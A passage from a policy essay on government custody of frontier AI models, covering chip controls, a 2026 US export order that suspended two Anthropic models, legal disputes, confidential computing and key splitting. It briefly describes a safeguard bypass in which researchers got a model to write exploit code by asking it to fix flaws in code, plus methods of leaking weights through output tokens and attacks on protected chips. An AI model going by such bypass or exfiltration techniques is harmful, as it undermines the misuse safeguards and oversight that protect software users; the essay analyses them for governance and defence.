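A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 900 times as many chips as running K3, so a government that watched only sites with thousands of processors would never notice a group running the model. K3 nevertheless has worrying abilities. When British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, which were tested without their misuse safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the result and advises small and middle powers to seek control over running models, because few of them can afford to train at the frontier. The same reasoning could lead a criminal group to run an existing model instead of training one.

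Chips still limit how much anyone can do with a model. One copy of K3 running on 32 H100s can handle only so many requests at once. A state that wanted to run 10,000 copies on the same hardware would need 320,000 H100s, nearly half of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China. The supply of chips therefore constrains an intelligence service that wants to attack thousands of targets at once, or an economy that wants to automate much of its office work.

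Control over hardware therefore replaces only part of custody. It gives a government something like the power the Commission had through Oak Ridge and Hanford, the plants that determined how fast the country could make new bombs. Whoever controls the supply of chips can slow a rival's training of new frontier models, keep most small groups from training them for now, and refuse further chips to a buyer who broke the rules. But the Commission also kept finished weapons in storerooms, and nobody could remove one without a directive from the president. A chip regulator has no similar control over a model that someone has already trained. By the time the regulator traced a smuggled server, its new owner could have used it to train a model and copied the weights to a drive.

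## Commercial use, private ownership and government orders on access

A regulator who controls chips has no direct control over a model that someone has already trained. But for 18 days in June 2026, the American government decided who could use two of the country's strongest models, without possessing the weights or the machines that ran them. It sent a letter to the company that sold access. This worked because the models were commercial services on servers that the company could switch off. The letter also cut off law-abiding customers worldwide.

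### A technology that has to be sold

The Atomic Energy Commission had no mass market to serve, because nobody sold nuclear electricity in 1947. When companies wanted to build power stations, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private firms own reactors under licence while the government still owned the fuel. In 1964 Congress let them own the fuel too, but weapons stayed in government hands. Congress could treat reactors and weapons differently because a power reactor runs on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb.

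Frontier models have no such dividing line. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the two models at the centre of the June dispute, Anthropic claimed exceptional results for Fable 5 in software engineering, office work and scientific research. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer misuse safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

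A model also has to be used to be worth its cost. A warhead can deter an enemy while it sits in a bunker, but a model that nobody can use earns nothing and loses value as competitors catch up. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so a company that withdraws a new model for 18 days loses about 15 percent of the time before others give away a comparable one. Companies still earn money from older models, but the newest ones attract customers who need the best.

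Critics of nuclear models for AI point to this breadth of use. In 2023 Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued that nuclear governance would not work for AI because it developed around a well-understood hazard and materials that inspectors can define and trace. In 2025 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, American specialists in defence technology, argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb, and that governments should regulate its uses sector by sector. On this view, an agency that locked up the best models would deprive many people of an ordinary tool to stop a few from misusing it.

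Supporters of an international AI agency modelled on nuclear ones reply that nuclear technology also has many uses. A reactor can make electricity, medical isotopes and plutonium, and since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency has both promoted peaceful uses and checked for military ones. Haydn Belfield, who proposes such an agency, would aim its checks at the largest training runs, which would exempt most developers and nearly all users.

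That reply is convincing for training, where inspectors can measure chips and electricity. It helps much less with a finished model, because a request to find the flaw in a program looks the same whether the sender means to fix the flaw or exploit it. The June 2026 order arose from such a request.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on Tuesday 9 June and released Mythos 5 the same day to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. American and British government evaluators had helped to test Fable's misuse safeguards for weeks beforehand. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that the US government had approved the releases.

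Researchers at Amazon then found a way round those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

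At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg (2026) published its main sentence, which required the company to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

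In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident. The order therefore covered foreign customers abroad as well as foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night and left its older models running. National Law Review (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

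Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, because every company's misuse safeguards have some weakness. On 30 June, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

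The company ran those tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the result. Within two days, though, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government has never published its own analysis. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's misuse safeguards, old and new, and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is describing their view accurately, it is hard to reconstruct the case for a worldwide ban.

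The government made its first concession on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees or to its own. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer misuse safeguards came back first because officials had a list of who would use it.

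Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments. He said publicly that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

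Anthropic also trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says it stops the technique Amazon found more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding work. Some wrongful blocking is unavoidable when attackers are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a classifier catches 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

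### Why the order reached every customer

Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners. Anthropic shut out Americans as well, saying it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Customers open an account with an email address and a means of payment, neither of which proves citizenship.

Better identity checks would have solved only part of the problem, because many people use Claude through other companies' products. A software company may build Claude into a product and sell the product to a bank, whose staff send requests to the model from a dozen countries. Anthropic sees the software company's account, but to comply selectively it would have had to know the nationality of every person using Claude this way. National Law Review warned that a company's internal tools or automated agents might be sending foreign employees' work to the banned models without anyone having decided to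 do so.

Even a good check would have left many violations. If a model had 100 million users, 40 million of them foreign, and the check wrongly passed 1 percent of the foreigners, 400,000 people would still have access that the order forbade. A company that had 90 minutes to act and faced penalties for each unlicensed export could be sure of complying only by switching the model off.

The terms of 26 June named organisations and exempted their foreign staff, so nobody had to sort individuals by passport. Custodians of atomic weapons had worked in a similar way, with a short list of people allowed near each bomb. Such a list suits a model that a few dozen institutions use to defend their networks. It does not work for a product on general sale, because the list would have to include everyone and so would not restrict access.

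### What the government controlled and what it never held

The government controlled access to the models, but the weights stayed on servers belonging to Anthropic and its cloud providers. The published terms did not require the company to surrender or destroy any copies. Officials could not have switched the models off or back on themselves, or used the letter to run them for their own purposes.

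The Atomic Energy Commission could hold up a transfer in 1961 because the weapons were in its storerooms. In June 2026 Anthropic, a private company, held the model, so the government could only order it to withdraw access. Anthropic complied because American law can punish it and because it wants to stay in business. Withdrawing access is one of several separate powers over a model, and the government depended entirely on the company to exercise it.

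An order of this kind works only if the model is closed and its owner is within reach of American courts. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, a letter three days later would have come too late. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary in Transformer, argues that an export control "only works on something that lives in one place", whereas similar abilities were appearing in other companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute had GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, attack a simulated network ten times each. GPT-5.5 finished the attack twice and Mythos Preview three times, a difference that means very little with so few attempts. Moonshot released a new coding model under a permissive licence in the week of the ban, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights days later.

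According to the same commentary, a ban can still gain time. This one gained 18 days against foreign customers of one company, but it also denied the models to people who were using them to repair software. Some European lawmakers, according to Sobhan, described the American power as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure AI of its own. Each use of that power gives customers a reason to move to open-weight models, which have no such switch, and a foreign government that takes the risk seriously may well choose one next time.

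### Whether an answer is an export

Commerce relied on two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. This notice, which officials call an "is informed" letter, goes privately to one company.

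*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, identified two new features of the order. It appeared to treat a model as a controlled item, and it treated remote use of the model as an export. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the user did not receive its technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. The firm reads the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power.

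*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the second claim more closely. Under the rules, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to technology is an export only if the technology is "released" to them. A customer who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The government's best reply would be that a rival can use the answers for distillation, but the rules already exclude object code from this kind of release, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

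The physical facts give the government's reply some force, given the campaigns that Anthropic itself reported in February. But those campaigns took millions of exchanges, and the June order did not distinguish between a reseller with 20,000 accounts and a Canadian paralegal. It is also odd that the department relied on an untested theory about answers when no rule specifically covered the weights, the clearest candidate for control. The Biden administration had written such a rule, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

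Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) was more generous, judging the legal authority plausible though the facts were murky. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Lutnick on 18 June that called the order an apparently significant new use of export law, with consequences for the whole American industry. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

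Critics objected to how the department reached its decision as much as to the law. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The 1946 procedure for disputes between the Commission and the military was slow, but each side knew who could object and to whom. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a standard process for assessing models, with remedies in proportion to the problem. In the June case, a smaller remedy might have been a new classifier, which Anthropic used to block the reported technique in under three weeks.

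### The voluntary review

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary program for developers to let officials examine strong models before release.

Officials build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public may wait longer than 30 days. The threshold covers only cyberattack ability, so a model that was good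 at designing pathogens but not at cyberattacks would not qualify.

Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. Just Security, a website on national security law, explains that he could not lawfully have imposed either requirement through the order, because a permit system needs a statute and the order invokes none.

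Officials had 60 days to design the details. On 4 August they reviewed the draft at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, but Forlini (2026) reported that there were no plans to publish it. According to Fortune (2026), outsiders could not find out, among other things, which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from left and right asked for publication in September and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

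There is a valid reason to keep the test itself secret, since developers could train for a published list of cyberattack problems and attackers could study it. That reason does not apply to the rules on who decides, by when, and how a company can appeal. Similarly, the number of atomic bombs was secret, but the Act that established who controlled them was public.

Whether the scheme is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that declines. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a liberal think tank, cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch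 on 8 July. In its account, the order against Anthropic served as a threat to the rest of the industry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a conservative think tank, had already called the programme an involuntary preapproval regime in all but name. Kessler did little to dispel that idea when a congressman asked what would make the next laboratory come forward. He answered that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal".

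Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, thinks that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, but he objects that outsiders cannot check how the power is used. In theory, he writes, officials could secretly give one political party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other's. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change within existing law. The department would publish technical parameters for the models that worry it, so that every developer could see the threshold.

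By early December 2026 Congress had changed nothing. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* described the federal regime as still largely voluntary, with the binding rules coming from states such as California and New York. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is now a second voluntary instrument alongside the August framework. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the six signatory companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves, and no statute requires them to keep these commitments.

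Three bills would give the Commerce Department compulsory powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which they describe as formalising what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Apart from an emergency power to halt a model, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time.

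### Whether the state should own the models

The three bills would regulate private companies but leave them as owners, whereas the Act of 1946 gave the government title to the material. One argument for government ownership of frontier models is that a company loses money every day it holds a model back, while a public agency with no sales to make could keep a dangerous model unreleased for a year. Officials who held the weights could also test them, count the authorised copies and close the service without having to persuade or threaten a company.

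Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the American government would take charge of the most advanced AI work within a few years, because no start-up could handle systems far more able than people. He expected the companies to work with the government roughly as aircraft makers work with the Pentagon, rather than be literally nationalised.

The law makes seizure difficult. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In June the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had no power to do so without Congress. Congress could authorise the seizure of frontier models, but the Constitution would require the government to compensate their owners. Compensation cost little in 1946, when the government had paid for nearly the whole atomic programme and others held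 only a little material. It would cost far more for frontier models because private investors paid for them.

Opponents also doubt that the state would get what it wanted from a takeover. In the steel case, the companies' own presidents stayed on to manage the mills for the government, and an agency that took over an AI laboratory would depend just as heavily on its existing staff. Unlike a reactor, engineers can leave, and Dean Ball predicts that the top ones would sooner join a start-up than move to a guarded site. Seizing one company would leave its competitors working, and seizing every American one would still leave DeepSeek and Moonshot. In their proposal on chips, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue that rivals would be able to see a state-run crash programme to build overwhelmingly powerful AI and would have strong reason to sabotage it.

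Abuse of power worries people who otherwise disagree about regulation. After the June order, R Street, a free-market institute, asked whether the government now had a switch to use against a laboratory whenever someone claimed to have found a weakness. R Street was objecting to a temporary ban by an outside regulator. A government that owned the laboratory could impose the same ban without sending a letter, and no company would be left to make it public. Civilian control of the bomb did not raise the worry about abuse in the same form, because nobody could use a plutonium capsule to draft laws, search citizens' messages or write campaign material.

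Governments can have much of the control over AI laboratories without owning them. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that the US government would probably never need to nationalise the laboratories, because it could combine narrower powers over security, investment and release as needed. The events of June fit that forecast rather well. Within three weeks the government had stopped one product, chosen the customers for another and obtained commitments about future models, while the shareholders kept their shares.

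The American government has recently been taking equity stakes in companies, an approach that lies between regulation and ownership. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of Intel, the chipmaker, mostly in exchange for grants it had already awarded, and took no seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public a share of the profits, but it would not let officials inspect the weights or stop a release. It would also give the government a financial reason to leave a model on sale if it sold well.

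The government made a different bargain with US Steel in June 2025, when it approved the company's purchase by Japan's Nippon Steel. It received a "golden share", which carries no claim on profits but gives the president a veto over certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. In an AI company, the veto could cover the release of a new model. A president would then have the power that Lutnick used in June, but on terms the company had already accepted and without the 90-minute deadline. A golden share would bind only companies that had agreed to it, which would not include Moonshot.

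## What custody of a model could mean

A golden share would let a president veto a release, and Lutnick's letter stopped a sale, but neither measure gives the government possession of the model. The value of possession to officials would depend on which powers come with it. In 1947, the custodian who stored a nuclear capsule also decided who could practise with it, knew when it left, and could keep it until the president directed him to hand it over. With a frontier model, each of those powers can belong to a different party.

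### Six custody functions

Control over a model consists of six functions: holding the weights, running them, permitting uses, altering them, inspecting use and withdrawing access.

Holding the weights means having a readable copy, so an encrypted file counts only if the holder also has the key.

Running the weights means controlling the machines that load them and do the calculations, a function several firms may share. *Security Model*, a documentation page from the Canadian AI company Cohere, lists four parties to a typical hosted service: the firm that supplies the computers, the software layer that loads the model, the supplier of the weights, and the operator who combines the pieces. Without special protection, the firm that supplies the computers can read anything in their main memory, so it also holds the weights, regardless of the contract's terms.

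Permitting uses means deciding who may use the model and for what. A company sets general rules through its terms, accounts and misuse safeguards, then applies them to millions of requests that nobody at the company reads in advance.

There are two ways to alter a model. Further training changes its weights. Standing instructions, the text an operator puts in front of every conversation, change its behaviour but not its weights. An insurance company might use such instructions to limit a model to questions about insurance. An inspector who compares the fingerprint of the weight file with an approved list will detect further training but not new instructions.

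Inspecting use means reading customers' requests and the model's answers, or records of them. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns of 2026 this way. Testing a model's capabilities doesn't show how customers are using it.

Withdrawing access means ending someone's ability to use the model. In June 2026 the American government could withdraw access only by ordering Anthropic to do so.

Anyone with a readable copy of the model and enough chips controls all six functions for that copy. They can run it, use it as they like, train it further, keep or delete the records, and switch it off. The company that trained the model has none of these powers over that copy. The table shows who controls each function in four arrangements.

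| Function | Company's own service | Copy in a government data centre | Downloaded open-weight model | Joint international project with licensed operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights | Company and its cloud providers | Agency; the company keeps its own copies | Everyone who downloaded them | Project and each licensed operator |
| Run them | Company, on its own or rented machines | Agency or its contractors | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Operators, and the project if it sells access itself |
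| Permit uses | Company, within the law | Agency, within its contract | Each user | Project sets the licence; operators choose customers |
| Alter them | Company; customers mostly by instructions | Agency if it can read the files, whatever the contract allows | Anyone with a copy | Operators, within the licence |
| Inspect use | Company | Agency; the company only if the agency agrees | Nobody but the user | Operators inspect customers; inspectors watch operators |
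| Withdraw access | Company, sometimes on government orders | Agency, for its own users | Nobody | Project, if operators cannot keep a readable copy |

When a company runs a model on its own service, it performs nearly every function itself, so one letter was enough to stop Fable 5. An agency with its own copy could run the model in an emergency without asking anyone. But the company would go on serving its other customers, and the agency could not see or stop what they did. The Commission's storerooms kept bombs from the military, but a government copy of a model would not prevent anyone else from using it.

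Belfield proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would train frontier models together. Users in the member countries could send their requests to the project, or the project could send the weights to licensed public or private operators, who would adapt the model and sell access in their own countries. He compares the second arrangement to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. Operators would need similar monitoring to stop them from passing on the weights or training dangerous abilities into the model.

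Comparing model weights to reactor fuel makes the proposal look safer than it is. Diverted reactor fuel must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb, and a power station uses up its fuel. An operator who diverts weights has a finished model and can keep it indefinitely. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions under joint ownership, with its partners consulted and free to leave, so control would not be equal. A partner that left after receiving the weights would keep a working copy unless the hardware prevented it.

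Belfield makes the transfer of weights conditional on a sufficiently secure information system. Deliberately dividing the six functions requires the same security. An owner who lets others run a model needs a way to do so without giving them a readable copy.

### Encrypted processing on today's chips

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and on its way across a network. To do the calculations, though, a chip needs the actual numbers, so the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs. Confidential computing, which Nvidia has built into its AI chips since the H100 generation, tries to confine that somewhere to the inside of the processors. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the machinery. An owner can use it to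 lock a model as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weight file, sends it to the data centre and keeps the key on a server elsewhere.
2. The data centre starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software whose memory the main processor encrypts. The data centre's own software never has that memory key. The AI chip starts in a matching protected mode and checks that Nvidia has signed its internal software.
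3. The processor and the AI chip each produce a signed report of their identity and of what they have loaded. The AI chip's signature depends on a secret that Nvidia burns into each chip at the factory. Engineers call this step remote attestation.
4. The owner's server traces the signatures back to the manufacturers and compares the reports with a list of approved configurations. If everything matches, it releases the key to the virtual machine.
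5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted link to the AI chip, which decrypts them into its own memory and does the calculations. The answers return over the same link.

The data centre now runs the model without holding it in any useful sense. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for such a service, and Anthropic names the security of model weights as one of the two main reasons to adopt it. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is working on production versions with OpenAI, and Amazon is doing the same with Anthropic. The method would also let a company run a closed model on a customer's own servers while keeping control of the weights. If the owner released the key for only a day at a time, and the approved software erased the weights when the key expired, the owner could withdraw access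 remotely by not renewing the key.

Attestation also helps detect alterations. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft publishes a policy for one service that uses attestation, specifying the approved versions of the model, the program that runs it and the standing instructions. An outsider can therefore check whether any of these has changed.

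Inspectors can even certify weights that they never see. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an auditing program in a protected machine tests the secret weights, for instance on how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in its input, and publishes the score with the file's fingerprint. Later, the server that runs the model computes the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and includes it in its signed report, so customers can check that the two match. The scheme keeps only the weights secret, because customers have to be able to read the server's program. With such a check, Prime Intellect's customers could have caught the altered DeepSeek model themselves.

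The protection slows models only a little when engineers set it up well. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine, which had eight Nvidia B200 chips, with confidential mode on and off. With it on, running a model was about 1 to 3 percent slower and training was 10 to 13 percent slower. Poor configuration increased the slowdown in running a model to 30 or 40 percent, mainly because each instruction from the main processor to the AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode and badly arranged software sends many small ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports similar slowdowns, under 7 percent for a small Llama model and almost none for a larger one.

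Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but paired runs on one machine are a sound method, and other measurements agree with theirs. Their training figure is less informative about frontier models because it comes from one machine. A frontier run uses thousands, and they did not measure the traffic between machines. They also assumed that the security works.

### Where the protection gives way

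Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied the security of Nvidia's system and found that outsiders can hardly examine it. Nvidia leaves the functions of several security processors largely undocumented, so the researchers had to infer them by intercepting messages between the chip and its software and comparing the results with patents. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. Their equipment supported only one protected H100 at a time, so the study does not show how secure the newer multi-chip arrangements are.

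The protected virtual machine on the main processor is a weak point, because researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology. The manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with updates, but until the operator installs them, an attacker may be able to break into the virtual machine. This would also defeat the protection on the AI chip, because the virtual machine sends the chip the weights.

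Encryption also does not fully protect the weights inside the AI chip. The chip controls which programs may read its memory, but according to *CloakLM* (2026) the weights are stored there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would slow the calculation too much. Nvidia does not claim to stop an attacker who opens the package and probes the wiring. Gu and colleagues call such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is reassuring if the attacker is a dishonest technician, but less so if it is a government with a data centre on its own territory, which could ruin many chips and would need to succeed only once for each part of the model.

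The Pentagon's old standard for control of a warhead was that taking it would require an act of force. The owner of an encrypted model kept in someone else's building roughly meets that standard but, unlike a custodian who lost a warhead by force, might not notice that the model had been taken.

This arrangement also requires trusting the manufacturers, whose signatures certify that a machine is protected. Someone who could forge Nvidia's or Intel's signatures could present an ordinary machine as a protected one and receive the key. A government that wanted to hold a model independently of American companies would still depend on two of them to vouch for its machines.

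Encryption can also weaken inspection. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post in favour of the technology, lists as advantages that the provider cannot read customers' requests and that a court cannot compel it to hand them over. A company could still block individual requests by running its misuse classifier inside the protected machine. But to recognise distillation, analysts need to compare prompts across many accounts, which they cannot do if they cannot see the prompts. A designer can let selected records out, but this reduces privacy somewhat. Gekker and colleagues list the lack of monitoring tools that work within these limits among the obstacles to wider use.

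Another approach uses mathematics that lets the chip work on the numbers while they are still encrypted. In *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Ganji (2025) said that this is possible for AI models and rejected the view that it could never scale, though she conceded that it is computationally demanding and gave no figures. She also warned that someone who measures a chip's physical emissions may still learn about the weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) takes the opposite view of the computational demands and calls protected processors the only pragmatic way to secure a running language model at present, which seems right for now for models with a trillion weights.

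### The secure weight module

Today's protected machines are general-purpose computers with security added. Even the best depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a separate device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do every calculation that uses them inside one sealed box.

The owner would check the box's signed report and then load the weights once. After that, the box would take in customers' requests and return answers, further signed reports and a few restricted error messages. It would have no command for reading the weights, no operating system, and no general instruction set that an intruder could repurpose. The weights would sit in a store that the owner could write to only once, joined by fixed connections to a separate memory for requests and answers. A monitoring circuit would raise an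 alarm if the chip did anything except its permitted operations, and the box would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

Banks already keep secret keys in sealed devices that work like this. The keys are short, the calculations are simple, and cryptographers spent decades proving that the answers reveal nothing useful about the key. A weight module would need to contain nearly a full AI chip, and no comparable proofs exist for language models.

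How quickly an attacker could steal a model's weights depends heavily on what the module returns with each answer. Suppose that an attacker finds a flaw that lets him hide one bit of the weights in every token of output. At 1,700 tokens per second, the speed of the four-processor machine in the earlier example, Mistral Large 4's 8.4 trillion bits would take about 157 years to leak. If the module also returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, as some developers want, and he could hide eight bits in each, he would get 160 bits per token and have the weights in about a year. With a thousand modules leaking at once, the first method would take 57 days and the second less than nine hours. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest returning fewer probabilities, withholding the model's written reasoning and adding a little random noise.

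Nobody has built a complete module. Firms that specialise in tamper-resistant hardware estimate that the enclosure alone would take between 18 months and four years to develop if it had to protect against the strongest states. Existing standards for sealed devices were not explicitly written with such attackers in mind. Gekker and colleagues estimate that the finished module is several years away and hope to keep the loss of speed below 10 percent. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for buildings that would do a similar job. They would run trained models at the fifth security level, with strict internal partitions and links that can physically carry data in only one direction.

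Even a working module would not prevent distillation, because a distiller needs only the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem and say that the module cannot reach its full potential until someone solves it. The module also would not stop a customer from getting the model's help with an attack, since the weights never have to leave the module for that.

Engineers must be able to correct faults in a module's internal software, but whoever can approve a correction could also approve a version that releases the weights. With today's chips, the manufacturer manages the keys used to approve updates by default. Who should hold them in a public system is a political question, but designers have to make sure the device can accommodate the answer before they build it.

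Taalas has gone furthest in turning a model into a physical object. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the company builds a model's weights permanently into the transistors of a chip that runs only that model, at about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of a graphics processor. A custodian could count these chips and lock them in a storeroom, and each could be in only one place. But their owner could not correct or improve the model, a serious handicap when open-weight models catch up within months. The factory would also need the weights as a file to make the chips, so someone would still have to guard that file.

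### Splitting the key

Encryption reduces the problem of guarding a terabyte of data to guarding a key, a number short enough to write on a card. Whoever has the key can unlock every encrypted copy, so an owner may not want any single person to have it. In 1979, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret into shares held by different people. A set number of shares recovers the secret, and fewer than that reveal nothing about it.

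Suppose the secret is 7 and three people are to hold shares, any two of which should be enough. The owner picks a random number between 0 and 10, say 3, and uses the rule:

share = 7 + 3x, modulo 11

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Holder 1 gets the result for x = 1, which is 10. For holder 2 the rule gives 13, which leaves 2, and for holder 3 it gives 16, which leaves 5. The owner then destroys the 7 and the 3.

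Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret because the rule adds the same amount at every step. Going from 10 to 2 modulo 11 means adding 3, since 13 divided by 11 leaves a remainder of 2. The secret is one step before holder 1's share, so it is 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart. Going from 10 to 5 means adding 6, or 3 per step, which again gives 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 are one step apart, and going from 2 to 5 means adding 3. The secret is two steps before holder 2's share, so it is 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

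On his own, Holder 1 knows only that his share is 10. The secret could be 4 if the random number was 6, or 0 if the random number was 10. Each secret from 0 to 10 fits his share with exactly one random number, and all the random numbers were equally likely, so he knows no more about the secret than someone with no share. The same argument holds for a real key, which has about 10^77 possible values instead of 11.

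The owner can choose how many holders there are and how many must agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief has a 5 percent chance of getting any one share in a year, each holder has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable on a given night, and all these events are independent.

| Rule | Thief gets enough shares in a year | Too few holders reachable on a given night |
|---|---|---|
| One person has the whole key | 5% | 10% |
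| Two holders, both needed | 0.25% | 19% |
| Three holders, any two needed | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Three holders, all needed | 0.01% | 27% |

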